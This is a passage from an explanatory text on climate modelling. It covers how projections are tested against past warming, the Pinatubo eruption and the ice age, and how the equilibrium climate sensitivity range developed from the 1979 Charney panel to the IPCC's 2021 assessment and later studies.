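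Other climate scientists objected, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, who replied in *Nature* with *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022). Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that simulations from hot models help researchers ask what would happen if sensitivity were very high. Hausfather and colleagues accept this use, and put the chance of an ECS above 5°C at more than 5%. They also concede that screening discards useful information. For example, projections of drought in southwestern North America differ widely between models for reasons largely unrelated to sensitivity.

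### Emergent constraints

A model's general skill at simulating the past is a poor guide to how much warming it will project, so researchers look for a particular observation that is a better one. An emergent constraint is a relationship, found across an ensemble of models, between something measurable today and something in the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models which warmed by 0.5°C over recent decades project another 1.5°C by 2100, models which warmed by 1°C project another 3°C, and the rest lie close to a line between them. If thermometers show 0.8°C of recent warming, the line gives an estimate of another 2.4°C by 2100. The uncertainty in that estimate comes from errors in the measurement and the scatter of the models around the line.

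Researchers have done this with the warming since 1970, when rising greenhouse gases caused most of the change in forcing. A model that warmed too much over those decades probably responds too strongly to these gases. The method substantially narrowed the range of projected warming in both the fifth and sixth phases of CMIP. Anyone who tests enough observations against a few dozen related models will find some correlations by chance, so it helps to have a physical explanation and a second generation of models. Tuning can still weaken the constraint. Schmidt points out that NCAR used the historical warming trend as a tuning target for its hot model.

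An earlier attempt to use observations in this way, for Arctic sea ice, proved unreliable. In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC based its sea ice projections on models selected partly for how well they simulated the past. Two years later, Dirk Notz showed that internal variability had distorted the selection. Natural fluctuations can speed up or slow down ice loss for decades, so a poor model can match the observed loss by chance and a good one can miss it. For the sixth phase, researchers instead ran each model several times and kept the models whose range of results included the observed ice area, allowing for measurement error. The selected simulations were more likely than the full ensemble to show an ice-free Arctic in September before 2050.

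## How can a model of the future climate be tested?

Governments have to act on climate projections for 2100 long before anyone can check them. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that even waiting would not settle whether to trust a model, because nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. Most of their examples concerned groundwater. The US government was planning to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and its contractors wrote about "validating" the models behind the safety case. The argument also applies to climate models.

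### Verification and adequacy

Mathematicians can prove a theorem because every symbol has a fixed meaning and nothing outside the proof can affect it. Oreskes and colleagues call such a system closed. A model of the Earth is open, because it depends on incomplete measurements and on assumptions about what the modeller left out. For example, engineers cannot know how easily water passes through every part of a mountain, and drilling enough holes to find out would change the flow.

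If a simulation disagrees with observations, the fault may lie in the theory, in one of many supporting assumptions or in the data. If it agrees, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model might fit equally well. A good fit therefore does not show that the model is true, just as finding a friend at home does not show that it is raining, even if she said she would stay home if it rained.

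Some hydrologists tried to get round this by tuning a model to half of their data and "verifying" it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model usually fits the second half badly, so the modellers adjust it again and the second half becomes part of the tuning. They also cite a review of five groundwater models, none of which had predicted the future accurately when researchers checked years later. They accept that successful comparisons make a model more credible, especially when the comparisons are numerous and varied, but they want modellers to describe a fit as good or poor instead of declaring a model valid.

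The philosopher Wendy Parker agrees that nobody can verify a model, but thinks it is also a mistake to talk of "confirming" one. Modellers know from the start that a climate model is false, since it may give a single temperature to a block of air 100 kilometres wide, and no real block has one. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) therefore proposes testing a narrower claim, that the model is adequate for a stated purpose. This means that particular people, using it in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose. She had already argued this in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), against Elisabeth Lloyd's view that matches with observations confirm the models themselves.

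An evaluator must first say what the model is for and how accurate it has to be. Some models can be ruled out by how they are built. One whose ocean has no currents cannot show how currents will change, however well it reproduces today's temperatures. Others can be tested directly against what happened, as when forecasters check a sample of a model's forecasts to find out whether it can predict dangerous storm surges 48 hours ahead. Weather forecasters check their models this way all the time, and Stainforth (2007) credits these checks with improving the atmosphere components that climate models share with weather models.

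Nobody can directly test a projection for 2100, because at most one of the scenarios will happen, and only once. Modellers instead test the model on a different task whose outcome is known, and then have to argue that the two tasks are similar enough for the result to carry over. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident. Engineers can test it with other materials in other places, but success on simple terrain is only weak evidence that it will work at a hilly site. She adds that evaluators seldom explain how they combine such results into an overall judgement.

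A model can also be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, cites the sixth phase of CMIP, in which researchers gave some models less weight, or none, when projecting future warming but still used them for certain other variables.

### Checking old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with five temperature records. Each comparison ran from the projection's year of publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection. This was an out-of-sample test, since nobody could have tuned the models to temperatures that had not yet occurred. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included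 zero.

Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little. To avoid blaming the physics for wrong guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing:

implied TCR = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in forcing from human causes, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing used for doubled carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed. The correction also counted against J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which had passed the first test, so it was not simply an excuse for bad projections.

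They also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores 0.

| Projection | Years checked | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A (high) | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
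| Hansen, 1988, scenario B (middle) | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C (low) | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

James Hansen's projections are the best known because he presented them to the US Congress in 1988. He called scenario B perhaps the most plausible of the three, and it overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%, which critics still cite as a failure. But forcing in scenario B also grew 27% faster than in reality, mostly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the old refrigerants. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that his model warmed roughly a fifth too much for a given forcing, which is within the test's margin of error. Scenario C did worse after this correction because its forcing stopped rising in 2000 while the simulated climate was still warming in response to earlier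 increases, which makes warming per unit of forcing a poor measure here.

Several projections from the 1970s were accurate partly by luck. The researchers assumed that the surface responds to forcing without any delay from the ocean, which gave too much warming, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gave too little. These errors roughly cancelled, as Oreskes and colleagues had warned could happen. Still, the researchers projected warming when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades, so they were not just extending a trend.

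The 17 projections cover overlapping decades of one planet's history, and three come from a single Hansen model, so they are not independent tests. The check applies only to the global average, so a model could pass and still have its rainfall wrong. Forcing from aerosols is uncertain, and over short periods the test barely distinguishes good models from bad ones. The skill score for the IPCC's 2001 projection, measured against forcing, could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98. Waiting longer would narrow the range, but by the time a projection is old enough to check, modellers have usually replaced the model that produced it.

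### The Pinatubo eruption

A quicker test came in June 1991, when Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted and spread a bright haze through the upper atmosphere. According to Trenberth and Dai (2007), the Earth reflected up to 2.5 watts per square metre more sunlight over the next two years. Hansen had simulated the cooling after the 1963 Agung eruption only once it was over, but this time his group published its forecast in January 1992, before most of the cooling. The group assumed nearly twice as much haze as the Mexican volcano El Chichón had produced in 1982. It forecast that the surface would cool by about half a degree, most strongly in late 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. The Earth did cool by about half a degree, the lower atmosphere was coldest about 18 months after the eruption, and new records followed from 1995.

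Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002), in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, used the eruption to test the water vapour feedback on its own. Water vapour in the air fell by about 3% as the atmosphere cooled, close to the 3.5% expected for half a degree of cooling at 7% per degree. Their model reproduced this drying. They then ran it with and without the feedback, a comparison that cannot be made on the real planet, and only the run with the feedback cooled as much as the Earth did.

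The eruption could not show how much the Earth eventually warms or cools under a lasting forcing. If the haze had stayed, a forcing of −2.5 watts per square metre and a λ of 1.16 would have cooled the surface by about 2.2°C. It actually cooled by about a quarter of that, because the haze cleared within a few years and the ocean slowed the response. Models with different ECS values can therefore cool by similar amounts. The test was also imperfect because volcanic haze mainly blocks sunlight while carbon dioxide traps heat, and because an El Niño in 1991 and 1992 offset some of the cooling. Later modellers know what happened after Pinatubo, so a match from a newer model is weaker evidence than Hansen's forecast.

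### The last ice age

Testing a model's slower responses requires a large climate change that lasted for thousands of years. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 280 before industrialization. Researchers estimate temperatures then from evidence such as the chemistry of fossil shells in the sea floor. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that the globe was 5 to 7°C colder than in the late nineteenth century.

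CESM2, from the American centre NCAR, is one of the "hot" models, with an ECS above 5°C. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it under ice-age conditions, and it cooled by more than 11°C. They traced the excess cooling to its clouds. The next year they eliminated most of it by removing an artificial limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds and calculating cloud processes in shorter time steps. These changes also lowered the model's ECS to about 4°C. Comparisons with the twentieth century had not revealed the problem, perhaps because NCAR had tuned the model to the observed warming.

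Simulating the ice age is a better way to find large errors in a model than to measure climate sensitivity precisely. The drop in carbon dioxide from 280 to 190 parts per million is 0.56 of a halving, which accounts for only about 1.7°C of cooling at a climate sensitivity of 3°C per doubling. Ice sheets, dust and other greenhouse gases caused most of the rest, and modellers have to reconstruct these from incomplete evidence. Because sensitivity can change as the climate warms, a model that simulates the ice age correctly could still be wrong about 2100.

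### Evidence that tuning has used up

Zhu and colleagues chose their corrections to CESM2 with the ice age in mind, so the corrected model's match with the ice age is no longer an independent test. They needed a different test, and found that the model also simulated twentieth-century warming well.

Some philosophers of science reply that researchers may legitimately use the same data to tune a model and to support it. Suppose one cloud formula matches satellite observations when a modeller sets its unknown quantity to a plausible value, while another does not match at any setting. The observations then favour the first formula, even though the modeller used them for tuning. This is a fair way to choose between formulas, but it does not show how accurate the chosen one will be in a much warmer climate, which is what people who use projections need to know.

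Researchers can also test whether a model obeys physical relationships that nobody tuned it to match. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, suggest such checks for models that learn from observations, because training can use up much of the historical record and leave less for testing. For example, theory indicates that global rainfall increases by only 1 to 2% per degree of warming, although water vapour increases by about 7%. These checks can catch a model that has learned to imitate past weather without the underlying physics. They cannot show whether its equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is correct, and Ullrich and colleagues note that even conserving mass and energy does not usefully constrain ECS.

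### The growing energy imbalance

Current models do not match some recent observations. The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. In *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth's Energy Imbalance*, Douville and Allan (2026) used a satellite-based reconstruction and found that the imbalance grew by 0.43 ± 0.26 watts per square metre per decade between 1985 and 2023. Most sixth-phase models simulate slower growth, yet most of them also simulate faster surface warming than has been observed.

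The imbalance N depends on the forcing and on how much extra heat the warmer planet sheds:

N = F − λ × ΔT

The surface warmed by about 0.23°C per decade over the period. With a λ of 1.16, the planet should have shed an extra 0.27 watts per square metre each decade, so the forcing must have grown by about 0.70 watts per square metre per decade to produce the observed trend in the energy imbalance. If the forcing grew more slowly, the planet must have shed less heat per degree than this λ implies. The trend is too uncertain for this calculation to show which is true, and researchers are split between the two explanations.

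One explanation is that forcing grew quickly because the air became cleaner. Aerosols reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so removing them lets in more heat. In 2025 Bjørn Samset and colleagues argued that efforts by China and its neighbours to cut air pollution had probably contributed to the recent acceleration in warming. Douville and Allan point out that in that case the models' error might be temporary, because countries can remove a given amount of pollution only once.

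Another explanation is that the models respond too weakly to warming, especially in their clouds. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the observed trend may be evidence against models with low climate sensitivity. Satellite data show that the imbalance doubled between 2001–2014 and 2015–2023 mainly because the Earth absorbed more sunlight, and that clouds were involved. But Richard Allan and Christopher Merchant, who studied this doubling in 2025, cautioned that it may not represent how clouds will respond in the long run. Fewer aerosols can also change clouds, so the change in clouds does not distinguish between the explanations.

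Douville and Allan think internal variability is very unlikely to explain the whole trend, and several earlier studies also found that outside influences caused most of it. Douville and Allan say scientists still debate how much is due to cleaner air and how much to the response to greenhouse gases, citing 2025 papers by Thorsten Mauritsen and by Audrey Minière and their colleagues.

Testing is difficult partly because different combinations of forcing and feedback can produce similar warming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models have both warmed by 1.2°C and both have an imbalance of 0.8 watts per square metre today. One has a forcing of 2.0 and a λ of 1.0, and the other has a forcing of 2.6 and a λ of 1.5. Under a forcing of 4, the first would eventually warm by 4°C and the second by 2.7°C.

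Douville and Allan used the observed temperatures and imbalance to adjust the models' projections. Under a low-emissions scenario, their average date for the imbalance to start shrinking moved only from 2050 to 2053, but the early end of the range moved from 2032 to 2043. To test the method, they treated each simulation from older, fifth-phase models as if it were the real Earth, and tried to predict the rest of it from its first part. The adjustment reduced the error in almost every case, which shows that the statistics work if the Earth behaves like one of the models. As they acknowledge, the method assumes that the truth lies within the models' range, and the observed imbalance gives some reason to doubt that.

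### The pattern of Pacific warming

Coupled models also usually simulate more warming in the eastern tropical Pacific than has been observed. Since about 1980 the western tropical Pacific has warmed, while much of the eastern part has warmed little or cooled. This difference affects the whole globe because warm water in the west heats the upper air throughout the tropics, which strengthens the lid of warm air that preserves low clouds over the cooler eastern ocean. In 2024 Kyle Armour and colleagues concluded that the observed pattern had slowed global warming and biased estimates of climate sensitivity based on the observed warming.

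Researchers disagree about what causes the observed warming pattern in the Pacific. Richard Seager and colleagues argued in 2019 that rising greenhouse gases produce it, and that models miss it because their eastern equatorial Pacific is already too cold. Others think the pattern is largely natural variability within the climate system, in which case the east may catch up and global warming may speed up for a time. Modellers can test this by running the same model many times and counting how often chance produces the observed pattern. It happens rarely, so either the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases or their simulated ocean varies too little over decades, and these two errors imply different futures.

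Douville and Allan accept that the same problem could affect their own estimate. They used the global imbalance of recent decades to predict the future imbalance, and the relationship between the two may change if the ocean starts to warm in different places.

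## How was the warming from doubled carbon dioxide estimated?

The Pinatubo eruption, the last ice age and the growing energy imbalance each provide some evidence of how strongly the Earth responds to a forcing. Governments need this evidence combined into one estimate with a margin of error. Since 1979 scientists have usually given that estimate as a range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

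### Five days at Woods Hole

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how reliable the existing calculations of warming from carbon dioxide were. The Academy assembled a panel of nine scientists chaired by Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They included the modeller Akio Arakawa, the oceanographers Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch, and Bert Bolin, who later became the first chair of the IPCC. The panel met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July, and its members consulted one another for some weeks afterwards. It included neither Syukuro Manabe nor James Hansen, whose groups had run the simulations under review.

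The panel asked only how the climate would change if carbon dioxide doubled. It did not forecast how much coal and oil people would burn, because its members did not consider themselves competent to predict how society would behave. The narrow question made the task small enough to finish quickly and gave later researchers a quantity they could all estimate without first agreeing about energy policy.

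Charney and colleagues reviewed five simulations, only one of which had been published. They took the others from a manuscript, a research proposal and private communications. They set aside a British simulation because its modellers had set the sea temperatures in advance, which largely determined the surface warming the panel wanted to estimate.

Manabe's three simulations warmed by about 3, 3 and 2°C, and Hansen's two warmed by 3.5 and 3.9°C. Only one simulation from each group had realistic continents, seasons and an ocean that could store heat. These two warmed by 2°C and 3.5°C, the range the panel gave for "the more realistic of the modeling efforts".

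The panel then considered whether each group's estimates were likely to be too high or too low. The convection formulas were likely to give too much warming in Hansen's simulations and too little in Manabe's. Snow and ice also reached too far towards the equator in Hansen's more realistic model, so warming could melt too much of it. In two of Manabe's models, they did not reach far enough. The panel therefore treated 2°C as a low estimate and 3.5°C as a high one. It subtracted only 0.5°C from the low estimate, because it had found no good evidence that low or middle clouds would limit the warming much. It added 1°C to the high estimate, because the effect of high clouds was less certain. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C. The panel called the bounds of this range "at best informed guesses".

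The panel also made a rougher estimate without the large models, by adding up the feedbacks from water vapour and snow. This gave a λ of 1.7 ± 0.8 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. With a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, the warming is 4/1.7, or 2.4°C, and the panel gave a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C. The close match with the other range is weaker support than it looks, because the same nine people chose the ± 0.8 by judgement.

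### Looking for something that would cancel the warming

All five simulations showed substantial warming, but they could all have left out the same process. The panel therefore looked for any known effect that could reduce the warming to almost nothing.

Clouds were the obvious candidate for offsetting the warming. The panel estimated that they would have to increase by about 10% at every level to cancel the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and it found no evidence of a response nearly that strong.

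The panel also considered whether the ocean could reduce the warming. Modellers usually assumed that only a surface layer about 70 metres deep warmed along with the air, so the climate would settle within a decade or so. The oceanographers on the panel pointed out that winds push surface water into deeper layers over more than half of the ocean. Over several decades, this would give the ocean nearly ten times as much capacity to absorb heat. This could delay the warming for a long time, but the ocean would stop absorbing extra heat once it had warmed, so the eventual warming would be the same. The panel warned that people might see no clear sign of warming until a large climate change had become unavoidable.

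The simulations also left out the heat that ocean currents carry towards the poles. The panel thought changes in these currents might reduce warming near the poles, but would mostly move heat around, with little effect on the global average.

The panel reported that it had looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and had been "unable to find" one. It acknowledged that it could never rule out an effect nobody had thought of, but critics now had the specific task of naming a process strong enough to cancel several watts per square metre. In 1982 another National Research Council panel, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: A Second Assessment*, examined several new papers that proposed a much lower sensitivity. It kept the 1979 range, although it regarded even the direction of the cloud feedback as unsettled.

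### Where the half degrees came from

In 2004 the journalist Richard Kerr published a simpler account of the 1979 range, which Manabe had given him. Manabe recalled telling the panel on its first day that his model warmed by 2°C. The next day Hansen said that his had warmed by 4°C. Charney chose half a degree as a reasonable margin, subtracted it from Manabe's number and added it to Hansen's. *Climate sensitivity* (Schmidt, 2006) gives much the same account, and RealClimate (2005), a blog Schmidt wrote for, said that the early range "stood on rather shaky grounds".

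This account and the published one both reach 1.5 to 4.5°C, but by different sums. The panel's report uses 3.5°C for Hansen's model and unequal margins of 0.5 and 1°C. Hansen's 4°C may have been the 3.9°C from his less realistic simulation. Charney may have worked out the range quickly during the meeting, and the panel may have added the detailed reasons in the following weeks. Manabe may also have simplified the story when he told it 25 years later. In both versions the evidence came mainly from two laboratories, and the width of the range was a matter of judgement. The published version is more useful because it gives physical reasons for each margin, which other researchers could test.

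The panel also left the meaning of its range unclear. Its summary put the warming "near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C". In older statistics, a probable error is a margin that has a 50% chance of containing the true value. But later in the report, the panel wrote that the warming "will be" in the range, which sounds much more certain.

### Forty years of nearly the same range

The IPCC used the panel's range in its first report and changed it little for the next three decades.

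| Year | Assessment | Range for ECS | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney panel | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 1990 | IPCC, first | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 1995 | IPCC, second | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2001 | IPCC, third | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 2013 | IPCC, fifth | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues, who studied how scientists advise governments, argued that the range survived partly because negotiators wanted a stable number to plan around. Modellers and the researchers who used their results also wanted a common reference. The range's meaning and the evidence behind it could therefore change while the numbers stayed the same.

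The 1990 report fits this argument. The models it reviewed gave estimates from 1.9 to 5.2°C, yet the IPCC decided that this was no reason to change the accepted range. The later reports fit it less well. The IPCC raised the lower end of the range in 2007, then lowered it in 2013 after several new estimates from the observed warming were low. In 2013 it also declined to give a best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed. In 2021 it halved the width of the range, which it probably would not have done if it had mainly wanted to protect a familiar one.

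Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University thinks that the range stayed the same because two kinds of progress offset each other. In comments to Carbon Brief that Skeptical Science republished, he said that the Charney panel's margin was much too small for what scientists knew in 1979. In his view, researchers later learned more about the climate but also became better at recognising their uncertainty. He therefore rejected some critics' conclusion that four decades of research taught scientists little about climate sensitivity.

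The ranges also differ in their level of confidence. The IPCC now uses "likely" for a chance of at least two in three. If the Charney panel meant its probable error in the old statistical sense, its standard deviation was about 2.2°C. The same 1.5 to 4.5°C, treated as a "likely" range, implies a standard deviation of about 1.6°C, and the 2021 range implies about 0.8°C. These figures assume a symmetrical bell curve, which is only roughly right for ECS.

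### Three lines of evidence

The narrower range in 2021 drew heavily on *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), a review by 25 researchers. The review used three lines of evidence to estimate effective sensitivity, which describes the response over roughly the first 150 years and is usually slightly lower than the full equilibrium value.

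**Process understanding.** Researchers estimate each feedback separately, from physical theory, satellite measurements and detailed simulations of clouds, and add the estimates to get λ. This evidence makes a low sensitivity hard to defend. For S to be 2°C, λ would have to be about 2. The Planck response, water vapour and snow together give about 1.6, so clouds would have to add about 0.4, but the IPCC's estimates for clouds run from adding 0.1 to subtracting 0.94.

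**The historical record.** Rearranging the energy-imbalance relation, N = F − λ × ΔT, gives the sensitivity from the warming since the nineteenth century:

S = F₂ₓ × ΔT / (F − N)

F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. With round numbers of 1.1°C for the warming, 0.8 for the imbalance and 2.3 for the forcing, S is 4 × 1.1/(2.3 − 0.8), or 2.9°C. But researchers do not know exactly how much aerosols have cooled the planet. If aerosols cooled it more and the total forcing was only 1.8, S is 4.4°C, and if they cooled it less and the forcing was 2.8, S is 2.2°C. The record is therefore stronger evidence against very low values of S than against high ones. Most researchers also adjust the result upward, because the unusual pattern of Pacific warming has probably reduced global warming so far.

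**Past climates.** An ice age lasts long enough for the oceans to settle, so N is close to zero. If ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gases reduced the energy budget by 8 watts per square metre, a plausible round figure, each degree of S would produce 2°C of cooling. An S of 3°C would have made the ice age 6°C colder than the nineteenth century, and an S of 4.5°C would have made it 9°C colder. The IPCC estimates that it was 5 to 7°C colder. This is the best evidence against a very high sensitivity, as long as feedbacks in a cold climate were about as strong as they are now.

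Sherwood and colleagues found that warming below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The cooling at the height of the last ice age was strong evidence against warming above 4.5°C, and the other lines together also made it fairly unlikely.

### Multiplying the evidence

Sherwood and colleagues combined the lines of evidence using Bayes' rule, which is used to revise a probability when evidence arrives. For each possible value of S, they estimated how probable the evidence from each line would be if that value were true. This probability is called the likelihood. They multiplied the likelihoods by a starting probability for each value, called the prior, and scaled the results to add up to 100%.

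The table uses invented numbers and allows only five values of S, each with a starting probability of 20%.

| S | Likelihood from processes | Likelihood from history | Likelihood from ice age | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| 2°C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.144 | 17.6% |
| 3°C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 62.7% |
| 4°C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 17.6% |
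| 5°C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 1.5% |

No single column constrains S much. With process understanding alone, the probability that S is between 2 and 4°C is 1.8/2.2, or 82%. With all three lines of evidence, it is 98%. A value of 5°C has some support in each column, but it could be correct only if all three lines were misleading at once, which is improbable if their errors are unrelated.

If the errors are related, the multiplication overstates what researchers know. For example, if all three columns came from one set of measurements and each contained the numbers in the process column, multiplying them would raise the probability of 2 to 4°C from 82% to 97% without any new evidence. Partly related errors, such as those of climate models that share some components, have a smaller effect.

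In practice, the three lines of evidence share some inputs. All three calculations use the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, so an error in it would shift them in the same direction. The forcing is known to within about 12%, so such an error would raise an estimate of 3°C to at most about 3.4°C. Climate models are a harder problem. Researchers use them to work out how Pacific temperatures affected the historical warming and to fill gaps between ice-age samples, so a fault common to the models could affect more than one line of evidence.

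The prior matters too, because two reasonable ways of expressing ignorance give different results. With a forcing of 4, values of λ between 1 and 2 correspond to sensitivities of 2 to 4°C, and values between 0.5 and 1 correspond to 4 to 8°C. Treating all values of λ as equally probable therefore gives the lower range of sensitivities twice the weight of the higher range, while treating all values of S as equally probable gives the higher range twice the weight.

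Sherwood and colleagues reported a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. When they repeated the calculation with other priors, with parts of the evidence weakened and with allowance for errors that are hard to quantify, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. The lower end was well above the Charney panel's 1979 figure in every test, but the upper end of the widest test matched the panel's 4.5°C. The IPCC drew on this work in 2021, but its experts weighed the lines of evidence themselves and settled on a slightly wider likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

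### The present dispute

Some researchers think that even the IPCC's central estimate is too low. *Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen et al., 2023) used the temperature difference between ice ages and warm periods to estimate an ECS of 4.8 ± 1.2°C, or 1.2°C for each watt per square metre of forcing. At that sensitivity, the forcing of 8 watts used above would have made the ice age 9.6°C colder, far outside the IPCC's range. Cooling of 7°C, the top of that range, would require a forcing of only about 5.8 watts. The disagreement is therefore about how cold the ice age was and how large the forcing was, and the geological evidence leaves both uncertain.

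In 2025, Hansen and his colleagues also argued from recent satellite data that the Earth is reflecting less sunlight because of a strong feedback, which implies an ECS of about 4.5°C. Estimates from the observed warming tend to be lower. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that is only 2.2°C, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.0°C, even after a correction for the Pacific pattern.

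Boardman and colleagues estimated the transient climate response (TCR), the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. They chose it because the real climate is still warming, so it resembles that experiment more than a settled climate. They used the warming from 1975–1985 to 2014–2024 as an emergent constraint on 31 models from the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, averaging the observed warming over four temperature records. They estimated a TCR of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C.

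Researchers tested whether the record heat of 2023 and 2024 showed that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists had thought. Adding data from 2020 to 2024 raised the estimate only slightly. Their result is about 0.1°C higher than earlier ones by the same method, and they attribute most of this to the Met Office's revised temperature record, which shows more warming this century. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences among the models, so a few more years of temperature data would not reduce it much.

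Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, put TCR at 1.9 to 2.6°C. They also began with surface temperatures, and those from 1981 to 2024 gave a best estimate of 1.7°C, close to Boardman's. They then used satellite measurements of the energy imbalance since 2001. Models agree fairly well on the total imbalance, perhaps because modellers tune for it, but disagree about its two parts, absorbed sunlight and the heat that escapes to space. Both have risen quickly in models with a high TCR. The real Earth looks more like these models, and the satellite data gave a best estimate of 2.4°C. No model matched both the observed temperatures and the observed imbalance.

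To explain the gap, they trained a statistical method on model simulations to remove the effects of internal variability. This raised the temperature-based estimate by only 0.1°C. Using temperatures from 2001 onward, the same years as the satellite data, raised it further to 2.0°C, and one family of models then matched both the temperature and satellite observations. They took their final range from the overlap between the two sets of results.

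This result deserves less weight than Boardman's for now. Gyuleva and colleagues presented it at a European geoscience conference in 2026, and the preprint they posted in March had not passed peer review. The overlap between two 90% ranges does not itself have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The study's upper limit of 2.6°C depends on 24 years of temperatures, and would have been 2.3°C if the team had used the 44 years since 1981, which internal variability affects less. If nearly every model fails to match temperature and energy imbalance together, the models may share a fault in how they link the two, which would undermine both halves of the estimate. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes there is no such fault.

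A rough conversion based on the emulator's relation, TCR = F/(λ + κ), makes the estimates comparable. It uses 4 for F and 0.89 for the ocean heat uptake, κ, as in the earlier example. Figures marked "about" come from this conversion.

| Estimate | TCR | ECS | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 (very likely) | 1.2–2.4°C | 2–5°C | All lines |
| Boardman and colleagues | 1.28–2.33°C | about 1.8–4.8°C | Surface warming since 1975 |
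| Gyuleva and colleagues | 1.9–2.6°C | about 3.3–6.2°C | Temperature and energy imbalance |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2023 | about 2.0–2.6°C | 3.6–6.0°C | Ice ages and warm periods |

The converted figures are least reliable at the high end, where a small change in κ makes a large difference. All the ranges still overlap between about 2.0 and 2.3°C of TCR. The 2026 studies differ more in how they interpret the observations than in the observations themselves.

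Researchers disagree partly about how to interpret sea temperatures in the Pacific. Boardman and colleagues treat the smoothed warming since 1975 as a fair measure of how the Earth responds to greenhouse gases, though they note that the pattern of sea temperatures may make this measure less reliable. Gyuleva and colleagues assume that part of the Pacific pattern is a temporary fluctuation that has hidden some warming, and they correct for it. If that part is instead a lasting response to greenhouse gases, the correction is mistaken and the hidden warming may not appear for a long time.

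The other is the cause of the extra absorbed sunlight. According to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*, the imbalance rose from an average of 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–2018 to 1.12 in 2013–2025. If warming and forcing are held fixed, using 1.1 instead of 0.8 in the historical calculation above raises S from 2.9 to 3.7°C. But both changed, and if cleaner air increased the forcing by a similar amount, most of the rise in S disappears. Researchers therefore get a high sensitivity if they attribute the extra sunlight to cloud feedback, and a moderate one if they attribute it to cleaner air. The updated aerosol data in CMIP's seventh phase may help to separate the two causes.

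## How was the observed warming traced to human causes?

Researchers still disagree about how strongly the Earth responds to carbon dioxide, but they have largely settled whether people caused the observed warming. They split that question into two tasks, detection and attribution. Detection means showing that a change is larger than internal variability can plausibly explain. Attribution means estimating, with a margin of error, how much of the change each outside cause produced. Callendar could do neither in 1938, because he could not measure internal variability or separate carbon dioxide from other causes.

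### A different pattern for each cause

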